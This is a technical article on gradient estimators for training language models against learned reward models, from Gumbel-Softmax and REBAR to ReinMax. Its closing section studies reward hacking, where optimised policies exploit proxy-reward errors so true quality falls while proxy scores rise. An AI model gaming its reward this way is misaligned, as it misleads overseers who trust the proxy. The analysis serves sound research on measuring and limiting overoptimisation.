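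The linear reward also makes the bias look smaller than it may be in practice. A reward model is a deep network, and its score for a blend of two tokens need not equal the weighted average of their separate scores. Huijben and colleagues note that the method requires the reward to be defined and differentiable throughout the space of mixtures. At moderate temperatures, the bias depends on how the reward model scores these mixtures, which are outside its training data.

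### The straight-through estimator

One remedy is to show the reward model a real token and use the soft one only for the derivative. This is the straight-through estimator, and in code it takes one line:

token passed on = one-hot − stop(w) + w

The function stop returns its input unchanged but has a derivative of zero. In the forward pass, the two copies of w cancel and leave the one-hot vector. In the backward pass, only the last w has a nonzero derivative.

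The idea of treating a hard step as the identity function in the backward pass is older than Gumbel-Softmax. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, credit it to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. They studied it in units that output 1 or 0 at random, called the estimator "clearly" biased, and noted that its sign is reliable only with a single layer of such units. It still gave the lowest test error in their small experiment on recognising handwritten digits, 1.39%, compared with 1.89% for an unbiased REINFORCE-type estimator.

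For tokens, the simplest version uses the policy's probabilities p in the backward pass, without Gumbel noise. Gourevitch and colleagues show exactly where its bias comes from. Because the changes in the probabilities must add up to zero, the true gradient can be written in terms of differences between rewards:

∂J/∂z_j = Σ_k p_k Σ_i ( r_i − r_k ) ∂p_i/∂z_j

Here k is the token the policy sampled and i is any possible replacement. The straight-through estimator takes the reward's slopes v at k and uses v_i − v_k in place of the reward difference r_i − r_k. It therefore gives an unbiased estimate of a first-order approximation to the gradient. The approximation is exact if the reward is linear. Otherwise, the error depends on how much the reward curves between tokens.

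The curvature can matter a lot. Suppose a second reward model scores mixtures as w_A³ + 2w_C³. It gives the real tokens the same rewards as before (1, 0 and 2), so the true gradient for C's logit is still 0.15. But its slope is 3 at A along A's weight, 6 at C along C's weight, and zero at B in every direction. The simple straight-through estimate for C's logit now averages 0.027.

Jang and colleagues combined the two ideas in straight-through Gumbel-Softmax, which passes on the winning token in the forward pass and differentiates the soft token made from the same noise in the backward pass. They argued that the two passes match more closely this way than when the backward pass uses p, which does not depend on the noise.

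Papers differ on whether lowering the temperature τ removes the bias of this combination. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) says a small τ gives low bias and high variance, as in ordinary Gumbel-Softmax. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025), a paper on image generation, argues that some bias remains even as τ approaches 0.

The cubic reward supports the second view. Over many draws in which C and B nearly tie, ordinary Gumbel-Softmax samples the slope evenly along the line from B to C. The average slope along a line equals the difference in reward between its ends, which is 2 here. The straight-through version measures the slope only at the two ends, each about half the time, and the slopes there are 0 and 6, which average 3. As τ approaches 0, the mean gradient for C's logit tends to 0.225 with the straight-through version and to the correct 0.15 with ordinary Gumbel-Softmax. This remaining bias will be small if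 the reward curves only gently between tokens.

An advantage of the straight-through estimator is that the reward model scores only real tokens. *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (2020) notes that the reward doesn't have to be defined for mixtures of tokens, as long as it has a derivative at each real token. The paper's refinement, Gumbel-Rao, lowers the variance of the gradient estimate, and a separate refinement, ReinMax, lowers its bias.

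### Choosing a temperature

Many trainers start with a high temperature, which gives smooth and steady gradients, and lower it during training so that the soft tokens come to resemble real ones. Jang and colleagues used this schedule in some of their experiments:

τ = max( 0.5, exp(−rt) )

where t is the training step and r is 0.0001 or 0.00001. With the larger r, the temperature falls from 1 to 0.5 in about 7,000 steps and then stays there. Nel lowers the temperature along a straight line.

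A temperature schedule may not be necessary. Maddison and colleagues kept the temperature fixed and did not find annealing important, and Jang and colleagues used a constant τ = 1 for one of their two main tasks. In their survey of applications, Huijben and colleagues found that many authors fix the temperature between 0.1 and 1. Others start it between 1 and 5 and lower it to between 0.1 and 0.5. The network can also learn the temperature.

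Maddison and colleagues offer one theoretical guideline, a temperature of at most 1/(n − 1) for n options, which guarantees that soft tokens never cluster around a particular mixture. Such clusters are a problem because an exact blend can carry much more information than a choice among n tokens, which carries at most log₂ n bits. A network may come to rely on that extra information during training, then perform worse once it has to use real tokens. For a vocabulary of 32,000, however, the guideline gives a temperature of about 0.00003, at which nearly every draw would have a gradient of almost zero. Maddison and colleagues found that much higher temperatures worked best, τ = 1 for four options and 2/3 for eight, and expected large vocabularies to tolerate temperatures well above the guideline.

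### The first experiments

Both 2016 papers used small networks with up to a few hundred discrete variables and tested them mostly on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. In one task the network predicted the bottom half of a digit from the top half, and in another it learned to generate whole digits. Neither paper trained a language model on human preferences.

Jang and colleagues reported the following losses for networks with 20 ten-way choices in each discrete layer (lower is better):

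| Estimator | Completing digits | Generating digits |
|---|---|---|
| Score-function | 73.1 | 110.6 |
| MuProp (score-function with a linear approximation of the loss as its baseline) | 63.0 | 107.0 |
| Straight-through | 61.8 | 110.9 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-Softmax | 59.7 | 107.8 |
| Gumbel-Softmax | 59.0 | 101.5 |

Ordinary Gumbel-Softmax did best on both tasks. The straight-through version was close behind on the first but slightly worse than MuProp on the second.

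These comparisons used one sample at a time and left out VIMCO, a score-function method that builds its baseline from the other samples, much as RLOO does. Maddison and colleagues compared the Concrete relaxation with VIMCO and got mixed results. With five samples and two linear layers, VIMCO reached a loss of 91.7 on generating digits, compared with 99.9 for the relaxation. With one non-linear layer, the relaxation did better, reaching 89.5 compared with 91.4 for VIMCO.

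In all these experiments, the objective was the network's own prediction loss on real images. There was no separate reward model whose errors the gradient could exploit.

### What a language model needs

At each position in the response, Nel's method adds Gumbel noise to the policy's logits and applies the softmax. The policy then multiplies the resulting weights by its embedding table to form a weighted average:

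e = Σ_i w_i E_i

where E_i is the embedding of token i. The policy reads e as if it were an ordinary token embedding and goes on to the next position. In the straight-through version, e equals the embedding of a real token in the forward pass, and the weighted average matters only for the derivative.

When the response is complete, the reward model receives the same weights but multiplies them by its own embedding table. This works only if each vocabulary entry stands for the same token in both models. A reward model from a different model family usually doesn't meet this condition, because families tokenise text differently. With REINFORCE the mismatch doesn't matter, because the trainer can turn the response into text and tokenise it again. Nel gave the reward model the same architecture and vocabulary as the policy. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*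 (2026), which uses reward gradients to steer a model that refines many positions at once, also starts by assuming a shared vocabulary but later relaxes this.

Some applications can be designed to meet the condition. *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system* (2025) trains a language model that produces speech as a sequence of sound tokens. Its reward is the log-probability that a second network recovers the intended text. The second network reads the sound tokens directly instead of the finished audio, so Gumbel-Softmax can carry the gradient back to the language model without PPO or DPO.

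Memory is the other main requirement. With 32,000 weights per position at two bytes each, a 500-token response takes 32 megabytes, and a batch of 64 takes 2 gigabytes. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) describes storing one such vector per step as minimal overhead, but it trains on noisy soft tokens with a REINFORCE-type method, which does not need to backpropagate from the reward through the whole response.

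Backpropagating through the generation process takes much more memory than REINFORCE. With REINFORCE, the policy can generate text without storing its internal calculations, then process the finished text once more to obtain the derivatives of the log-probabilities. With Gumbel-Softmax, the response itself depends on the parameters, so the backward pass needs the policy's internal state at every generation step, as well as the reward model's. Nel saves memory with activation checkpointing, which discards most intermediate results and recomputes them during the backward pass, but this takes extra time.

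An early token affects the reward directly and through every later token that depends on it. Each soft token on such a path contributes another factor of 1/τ to the gradient, so a low temperature can make gradients much more erratic in a long response than the one-token example suggests.

To save more memory, Nel applies Gumbel-Softmax only to the 256 tokens with the highest logits at each position. With a vocabulary of 32,000, this stores 1/125 as many weights. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) also combines Gumbel noise with top-k truncation, to construct soft tokens for a model to read while it reasons. It relies on Luce's choice axiom, which states that the relative odds of two options do not depend on what else is available, so dropping the unlikely tokens does not change the relative odds of the rest.

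However, truncation adds its own bias. The trainer selects the 256 tokens before adding noise, so a token outside the list can never be chosen, and its logit gets no gradient from the reward at that position. In the three-token example, keeping only two tokens would remove C. That would happen to protect the policy from the reward model's mistake, but truncation would also exclude a rare token that deserved its high reward.

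## Can a gradient estimate be both unbiased and low in variance?

REINFORCE gives an unbiased but noisy gradient estimate. Gumbel-Softmax at a moderate temperature reduces the noise but introduces bias. REBAR and RELAX combine the two methods into an estimate that is unbiased and usually less noisy than REINFORCE, but they require extra computation, which becomes substantial when the reward model is large. Other methods accept some bias and aim for a better tradeoff between bias and variance.

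### Pathwise estimates can be noisier

Mohamed and colleagues show with simple functions that no gradient estimator is always the best, although researchers often treat low variance as a general property of pathwise estimators. The paper's examples use a continuous random variable, for which the score-function and pathwise estimators are both unbiased, so they compare only variance.

Suppose x follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1, the reward is sin(kx), and the trainer wants the derivative of the average reward with respect to μ. The pathwise estimate is the slope of the reward at the sampled point, k cos(kx). The score-function estimate is sin(kx)(x − μ), because x − μ is the derivative of the log-density. A sine is never larger than 1 in size, so the variance of the score-function estimate is at most 1 for every k. The pathwise estimate contains the factor k, so its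 variance grows roughly with k². At μ = 0, the exact values are:

| k | Exact gradient | Variance, pathwise | Variance, score-function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.006 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 1.93 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.00002 | 12.5 | 0.50 |
| 10 | almost 0 | 50 | 0.50 |

(Mohamed and colleagues plot cos(kx), which behaves the same way.) The pathwise estimator is far better when the reward varies gently, but it loses its advantage once k passes about 1.1.

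This can happen even when the reward doesn't swing widely. For example, a reward of x has a slope of 1 everywhere. Adding a ripple of 0.1 sin(100x) changes the reward by at most 0.1 and leaves the gradient of the average reward at 1. But the slope now ranges from −9 to 11, which raises the pathwise variance from 0 to 50. The score-function variance stays at about 2.

In general, the square of the reward's steepest slope limits the variance of a pathwise gradient estimate. Mohamed and colleagues point out that this limit does not depend on the number of parameters, which is why pathwise estimates work well in large problems with smooth rewards. But a reward model is a deep network trained to give the right scores, and nothing in the usual loss controls its slopes. If its score changes sharply with small changes in a token's embedding, those steep slopes add noise to the policy's pathwise gradient.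 REINFORCE avoids this source of noise because it uses only the scores.

### REBAR

A control variate is a random quantity that rises and falls with the estimate and whose average can be calculated separately. Subtracting it removes the noise they share, and adding its average back leaves the mean unchanged. A baseline multiplied by ∇ log p is the simplest case because its average is zero. But a baseline can't depend on which token the policy sampled, so it can't remove the noise that comes from that choice.

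Tucker, Mnih and colleagues (2017), in *REBAR*, found a control variate that does depend on the sampled token. For a single token, the procedure is:

1. Add Gumbel noise to the log-probabilities, take the winning token y, and obtain its reward r(y). Multiplying r(y) by ∇ log p(y) gives the REINFORCE estimate.
2. Draw new noise, restricted to noise that would have made y win. Apply the softmax at temperature τ to get a soft token w̃, and subtract its score r(w̃) from r(y) before multiplying.
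3. Use the original noise to make a soft token w. Add the pathwise gradient of r(w), and subtract the pathwise gradient of r(w̃).

With a coefficient η that scales the correction, the complete estimate is

ĝ = [ r(y) − η r(w̃) ] ∇ log p(y) + η ∇r(w) − η ∇r(w̃)

The restricted noise in step 2 has a simple formula. Each E_i is an exponential random number, computed as −log u for a uniform u. The winner's sum is −log E_y, and the sum for every other token is −log( E_i/p_i + E_y ), which is always smaller than the winner's.

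Step 3 restores the mean exactly. Drawing a winner and then noise consistent with it is the same as drawing noise directly, so the average of r(w) equals Σ_y p_y E[ r(w̃) | y ]. The product rule then gives

∇E[ r(w) ] = E[ r(w̃) ∇ log p(y) ] + E[ ∇r(w̃) ]

Rearranged, this says that the term subtracted in step 2 has the same average as the two terms added in step 3.

In the three-token example with the linear reward model, the draw from the previous section made C the winner, and at τ = 1 the pathwise gradient for C's logit was 0.353. Suppose that the restricted noise uses exponential numbers of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 for A, B and C. The second soft token is then 8% A, 20% B and 71% C, and it scores 1.51. With η = 1, the REBAR estimate for C's logit is

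(2 − 1.51) × 0.9 + 0.353 − 0.026 ≈ 0.77

For the same winner, REINFORCE gives 1.80 without a baseline and 1.35 with a baseline of 0.5. The exact gradient is 0.15, so 0.77 is still too high, but closer than either REINFORCE estimate.

The temperature no longer affects the bias, only the variance. At a very high temperature, every soft token is nearly the same even mixture, so r(w̃) acts as a constant baseline. At a very low temperature, r(w̃) is almost equal to r(y), so the REINFORCE term nearly vanishes and most of the variance comes from the noisy pathwise gradients. Tucker and colleagues adjust τ and η during training to minimise the variance without changing the estimate's mean.

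When the reward model scores mixtures badly, the errors bias the gradient in Gumbel-Softmax, but in REBAR they cancel on average and can only add noise. REBAR doesn't correct the reward model's errors on real tokens, so it would still raise the probability of C.

Tucker and colleagues illustrate the danger of bias with a policy that chooses 0 or 1 and has a loss of (b − 0.45)², where b is the choice. The loss is 0.2025 for 0 and 0.3025 for 1, so the best policy always picks 0. But a blend of 0.45 would have zero loss. Gumbel-Softmax settled on a policy that still chose at random, while the unbiased methods learned to always pick 0. Lowering the temperature fixed the problem in this small example.

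REBAR's gains were modest on larger tasks. When training a non-linear network to generate handwritten digits, it reached a training loss of 101.1, compared with 102.2 for NVIL (REINFORCE with a learned baseline) and 102.8 for Gumbel-Softmax. With one linear layer, Gumbel-Softmax was slightly ahead, at 111.3 compared with 111.6 for REBAR. Gumbel-Softmax also did better on unseen digits with the non-linear network, with a loss of 99.5 compared with 100.7, so REBAR's better gradients improved optimisation but didn't prevent overfitting.

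### RELAX

REBAR requires a differentiable reward model that accepts soft tokens. Grathwohl, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *Backpropagation through the Void*, object that it relies on "essentially undefined behavior", since nobody designed the reward to score mixtures. Their method, RELAX, replaces the reward model in the correction terms with a separate neural network c:

ĝ = [ r(y) − c(w̃) ] ∇ log p(y) + ∇c(w) − ∇c(w̃)

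The estimate is unbiased for any differentiable function c that scores the soft tokens, because the argument for unbiasedness relies on no other property of c. The real reward enters the estimate only as the number r(y), as in REINFORCE.

Grathwohl and colleagues train c directly to reduce variance, though it could instead be trained to predict the reward. The variance of the gradient estimate ĝ is E[ĝ²] − (E[ĝ])², and changing c does not affect the second term. The trainer can therefore square each estimate, differentiate the square with respect to c's parameters, and update them by gradient descent while the policy trains.

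Grathwohl and colleagues compared RELAX with advantage actor-critic (A2C), which uses a learned value function as its baseline, on small control problems where the policy chooses among a handful of actions at each step. RELAX solved a pole-balancing task after an average of 472 episodes, compared with 1,152 for A2C, and a simulated moon landing after about 69,000, compared with 162,000. On digit generation with a non-linear network, RELAX had a lower training loss than REBAR (78.1 compared with 81.0) but a higher validation loss, which they attribute to overfitting.

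*Improved Gradient-Based Optimization Over Discrete Distributions* (2018) traces RELAX's remaining variance to the REINFORCE term and the derivative of the restricted soft token. The paper's variant, RELAX+, multiplies the REINFORCE term by a number between 0 and 1. This lowers the variance but makes the estimate biased. RELAX+ also takes about 40% less compute to run.

### The cost in reward-model runs

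For a response of one token, the estimators need the following for each sample:

| Estimator | Reward model, forward | Reward model, backward | Other network |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 | 0 | none |
| Gumbel-Softmax | 1 | 1 | none |
| REBAR | 3 | 2 | none |
| RELAX with a separate c | 1 | 0 | c: 2 forward, 2 backward, plus its training |

The reward model is frozen, so a backward run only needs derivatives with respect to its input and takes about as much compute as a forward run. By this count, one REBAR estimate takes as much compute as scoring five REINFORCE samples. Averaging five samples divides REINFORCE's variance by five, so REBAR is worthwhile only if it reduces variance by more than that, ignoring the compute needed to generate the text. Tucker and colleagues make a similar allowance, estimating that a REBAR step takes twice as much compute as an NVIL step and noting that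 a fair comparison would give NVIL two samples.

The extra runs add little computation when the network is small. But a reward model with 7 billion parameters needs about 7 trillion arithmetic operations to score a 500-token response, so five runs need about 35 trillion.

A worse problem is that REBAR's computation grows with the length of the response. When random choices come in sequence, REBAR builds a separate control variate for each one, keeping the earlier choices discrete and relaxing that choice and all later ones. Tucker and colleagues count one pass through the network per layer of choices. In a language model, every token is a new layer, so a 500-token response would need 500 soft continuations, each scored separately. Tucker and colleagues also discuss versions that avoid the repeated passes.

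RELAX runs the large reward model only once, and c can be much smaller than that model. But RELAX reduces variance only to the extent that c predicts how the reward depends on the sampled tokens, which for text is close to the reward model's own task. Tucker and colleagues mention reinforcement learning only as a possible application, and neither they nor Grathwohl and colleagues tested a language model with a learned reward.

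### Gumbel-Rao and ReinMax

The improved versions of the straight-through estimator need only one forward and one backward run of the reward model. They remain biased.

Gumbel-Rao starts from straight-through Gumbel-Softmax, where the reward model receives only the winning token. Many noise draws produce the same winner, and they all give the same reward and slopes, so only the derivative of the softmax differs between them. Gumbel-Rao therefore uses REBAR's formula to draw K sets of noise consistent with the winner, and averages the softmax derivatives. *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* proves that this averaging leaves the mean unchanged and cannot increase the expected squared error.

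The benefit is greatest at low temperatures. With the linear reward model and τ = 0.01, ordinary Gumbel noise gives the gradient for C's logit a variance of about 4.5. Averaging over 100 consistent draws reduces this to roughly 0.09, and averaging over all consistent draws reduces it to about 0.04. The remaining variance comes from which token was sampled, so only more samples from the policy can reduce it.

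In experiments on parsing arithmetic expressions and generating digits, Gumbel-Rao trained faster and generally gave better test results. The gains were clearest at low temperatures and small batch sizes. Larger batches already average out the same noise. *Beyond ReinMax* reports that Gumbel-Rao took about three times as long as the other straight-through methods in its experiments, which used small networks. Gumbel-Rao's extra draws don't involve the reward model, so they would take up a smaller share of the running time when that model is large.

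ReinMax, which *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* (2023) introduced, reduces the bias of the simple straight-through estimator. That estimator approximates the difference in reward between two tokens by the slope at the sampled one. ReinMax averages the slopes at both tokens, a rule known in numerical mathematics as Heun's method. It manages this from a single sample because every pair of tokens comes up in two ways, with either token as the sampled one, and each case can supply half the average. If y is the sampled token and v holds the reward's slopes there, ReinMax at τ = 1 simplifies to

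gradient for any other token j: ½ p_j ( v_j − v_y )

gradient for y: ½ Σ_j p_j ( v_y − v_j )

This is also the formula that Gumbel-Rao approaches as its temperature goes to zero, if it averages over all consistent noise.

Gourevitch and colleagues note that averaging the two slopes is exact for a quadratic reward. The table compares three reward models that give the real tokens the same rewards (1, 0 and 2) but score mixtures differently. Each entry is the mean gradient for C's logit, which should be 0.15, with the variance in brackets.

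| Estimator | Linear: w_A + 2w_C | Quadratic: w_A² + 2w_C² | Cubic: w_A³ + 2w_C³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, baseline 0.5 | 0.15 (0.16) | 0.15 (0.16) | 0.15 (0.16) |
| Straight-through | 0.15 (0) | 0.018 (0.014) | 0.027 (0.031) |
| ReinMax | 0.15 (0.04) | 0.15 (0.30) | 0.225 (0.69) |

ReinMax removes the bias for the quadratic reward and reduces it for the cubic one, but its variance is higher than that of REINFORCE with a baseline. For the quadratic reward, its estimates are identical to those of REINFORCE without a baseline. Straight-through has no variance for the linear reward because the slopes are the same at every token.

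Measurements on real networks show the same tradeoff between bias and variance. *Beyond ReinMax* reports that in a small trained network, the standard deviation of the gradient estimates was 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for straight-through, so ReinMax's variance was about seven times as large. The paper proposes two methods to reduce this variance. ReinMax-Rao replaces the noisiest part of the formula with a Gumbel-Rao estimate, and ReinMax-CV uses the difference between a single noise draw and the Gumbel-Rao average as a control variate. Both added some bias but outperformed ReinMax in training networks that compress and reconstruct images.

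### Choosing samples that overlap less

Changing how the samples are drawn can also reduce variance. If a policy gives one token a probability of 98%, two independent samples are both that token 96% of the time. A leave-one-out baseline then gives both an advantage of zero, so the pair contributes nothing to the gradient.

Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2020, *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement*) draw distinct samples and reweight them to keep the estimate unbiased. For each sample, the others also serve as a control variate, with no further runs of the model. In their tests on a toy problem, an image model and a structured prediction task, their estimator was the only one consistently among the best for both confident and undecided policies. The gain should be smaller for long responses, which rarely repeat word for word unless the policy is very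 confident.

Antithetic sampling pairs each random number u with its opposite, 1 − u. In the three-token example, the sampler returns A for low values of u and C for high ones, so a pair never contains two As or two Cs. With a baseline of 0.5, the gradient estimate for C's logit has a variance of 0.063 when averaged over such a pair, compared with 0.081 for two independent samples. The benefit depends on how the sampler orders the tokens, and a large vocabulary has no natural order. *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* suggests antithetic draws for Gumbel-Rao's inner average but does not test them.

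### SofT-GRPO: soft tokens without a reward gradient

A model that uses soft tokens can be trained with a policy gradient instead of a pathwise gradient. *SofT-GRPO* (Zheng, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does this with language models that reason in soft tokens and then write the answer in ordinary ones. The soft tokens come from Gumbel-Softmax, as in Nel's method.

The trick is to treat the noisy sums x_i = log p_i + g_i as the policy's action. They are continuous, but their probability density is known, and its logarithm is

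Σ_i [ −(x_i − log p_i) − exp( −(x_i − log p_i) ) ]

The trainer records the sums during generation and holds them fixed. The derivative with respect to log p_i is then 1 − exp(−g_i), which is positive for tokens whose noise was positive. Multiplying by the advantage makes those tokens more probable after a good answer and less probable after a bad one. The method keeps GRPO's group advantages, ratios and clipping, but it uses densities instead of probabilities for the soft tokens, and it never differentiates the reward.

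Using the noise as the action makes the gradient noisier. For C's logit in the three-token example, the derivative of the log-density has a variance of 0.83, compared with 0.09 for the derivative of a sampled token's log-probability. When only the winning token affects the reward, the trainer can average out the rest of the noise, and Tucker and colleagues explain that REINFORCE on discrete tokens already does this. SofT-GRPO cannot average it out because the next reasoning step takes the whole mixture as input.

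Zheng and colleagues tested the method on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Its average accuracy was 0.13 percentage points higher than ordinary GRPO's when the model had one attempt at each problem, and 2.19 points higher when one correct answer in 32 attempts was enough. The first difference is too small to show much of an advantage. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so the experiments don't test how soft tokens behave with a learned reward model.

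## What goes wrong when a policy is optimised hard against a learned reward?

Because the errors are in the reward model, overoptimisation can happen with a perfect gradient estimator, or with no estimator at all. The KL-penalised optimum, which weights each token's reference probability by exp(r/β), shows this directly. For the three-token policy it gives these results, with KL in nats, the unit that natural logarithms produce:

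| β | A | B | C | KL | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 1.06 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 0.27 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 2.02 | 1.94 | 0.05 |

The proxy reward rises throughout the table, while the true reward rises and then falls. As β shrinks, a token gains probability only if its proxy reward is above the current average. The average starts at 0.5, so A (reward 1) and C (reward 2) both gain probability while B loses it. The true reward peaks at 0.38 when β is about 1.12, where the average proxy reward reaches 1. At smaller β, A's proxy reward is below average, so A also loses probability to C. The true reward is back to its starting value of 0.30 when β is about 0.56.

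Someone watching only the proxy reward would see steady progress throughout.

### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n sampling uses a reward model without training the policy. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

With the three-token policy, best-of-n returns C if at least one of the n samples is C, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ. It returns B only if every sample is B, with probability 0.6ⁿ, and otherwise it returns A.

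| n | A | B | C | KL | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 1.21 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 1.06 | 1.55 | 0.41 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 1.62 | 1.81 | 0.19 |

Under best-of-n, the true reward also rises and then falls, peaking at n = 4. The peak is higher than under the KL-penalised optimum because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores. Best-of-n would treat C the same way if C scored 1.01 instead of 2, whereas the factor exp(r/β) in the KL-penalised optimum grows exponentially with the error. Using only the ranking no longer helps once n is large enough, because C still ranks first and is chosen whenever it is sampled.

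*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, the true reward under best-of-n either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. The paper calls the point at which the true reward starts to fall the hacking threshold.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) shows how misleading the proxy's own scores can be. Its experiment used three reward models to pick from up to 405 responses, then had a separate reward model score the picks. Of the three, the ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model scored its own picks highest, but the separate model scored those picks lowest.

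### The original measurements

Measuring overoptimisation takes a huge number of human judgements, because the true reward must be estimated reliably at each level of optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with the gold model and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

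Two simple curves fitted the gold score. With d = √KL, where KL is the divergence from the starting policy, and with the starting policy's score set to zero, the curves are

best-of-n: R = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (a − b log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly, reaching zero at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak.

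Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, then used it to predict results up to n = 60,000. The predictions held up well, which is better evidence for the curve than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, so training could go further before quality fell. For reinforcement learning, a was almost the same at every size. More comparisons also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000, even large reward models did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved results, but four passes over the same comparisons were no better than one. The size of the policy made little difference. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL.

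Random errors alone cannot explain the fall. Suppose that the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and that both follow normal distributions. Selecting for a high proxy reward then selects partly for lucky noise, and the expected gain in true reward is a fixed fraction of the gain in proxy reward:

true gain = proxy gain × Var(true) / ( Var(true) + Var(noise) )

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in proxy reward is real. The true reward falls only if the errors get worse as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the policy moving towards kinds of text that the reward model never saw in training, where its scores are less reliable. For example, a reward model trained on data with no excessively long answers may learn that longer answers are better.

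These experiments used GPT-3 models and one family of prompts, and the gold model was also a learned reward. They leave out any gap between what the labels reward and what people want. But the reinforcement learning curve has turned out to apply more widely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality.

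### Measurements from 2026

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, revisited the effect of the amount of data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 responses. This peak grew very slowly, in line with √log M.

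They also derive a limit on the possible gain. If true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no method that learns from M comparisons and stays within a KL budget K can improve the average reward by more than

σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the fraction of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. Past a certain point, a larger KL budget can't bring any more true reward because the comparisons don't contain enough information. Ten times as many comparisons justify at most about 2.3 extra nats. The experiments support the general shape better than the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well as √log M (an R² of 0.990 compared with 0.992), although growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted existing responses and did not train a policy.

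In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters, using RLOO with a KL coefficient of 0.005. Each policy was trained against a Qwen and a Llama reward model of equal accuracy, and the average score of two larger reward models served as the gold reward. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward. This share grew steadily during training, from 7% after 50 steps to 39% after 600 in one run. The gold reward in that run peaked at step 370 and then stayed level, so almost none of the later gain in proxy reward was matched by a gain in gold reward.

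The gold reward fell by at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak in these experiments, but other experiments have found much larger falls. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories, using language models as judges to choose the better of two drafts. With one 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's Elo rating from a larger gold judge rose to 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, the version at the peak would win about 85% of comparisons with the final one. That judge reasoned before it answered. Such judges agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of stories more often than judges that answered immediately did, but the judges that answered immediately produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore weak evidence of how good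 a policy it will produce.

The damage can also begin early. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a small study of legal reasoning, GRPO raised the proxy reward from −0.35 to −0.09 between steps 15 and 45, while accuracy on 84 test examples fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL at step 45 was only 0.007, but if this was measured per token, as training software often does, the divergence for whole responses would be much larger. The test sample is small, but accuracy also fell in a comparison on 320 examples before and after training, where 141 answers went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right.

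These results suggest that the gap between proxy and true reward normally grows, but how far true reward falls, if it falls at all, depends on the setup. The KL value at which the fall begins also varies.

### What the KL penalty can and cannot do

The KL penalty discourages the policy from favouring responses that are rare under the reference model. If the reference model gives a response with probability one in a million, a policy that gives it half the time has a KL divergence of at least 6.2 nats from the reference model. Many of the strange texts that fool reward models have a reference probability far below one in a million.

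However, the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the response's rarity. For a response a thousand times rarer, at one in a billion, the divergence is 9.7 nats.

The penalty also measures only how far the policy has moved, not whether it improved. In the three-token example, a policy that always chose A would have a true reward of 1 and a KL of 1.20 nats. The optimum at β = 0.5 has a similar KL, 1.06 nats, but a true reward of only 0.27. No value of β produces a true reward above 0.38, because β only controls how closely the policy follows the proxy reward.

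Experiments broadly support this. Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early. Runs with different penalty coefficients followed the same curve of gold reward against KL, and those with a stronger penalty only converged sooner. At a given KL, the penalty increased the proxy reward but did not measurably increase the gold reward. They warn that this finding may depend on the training settings.

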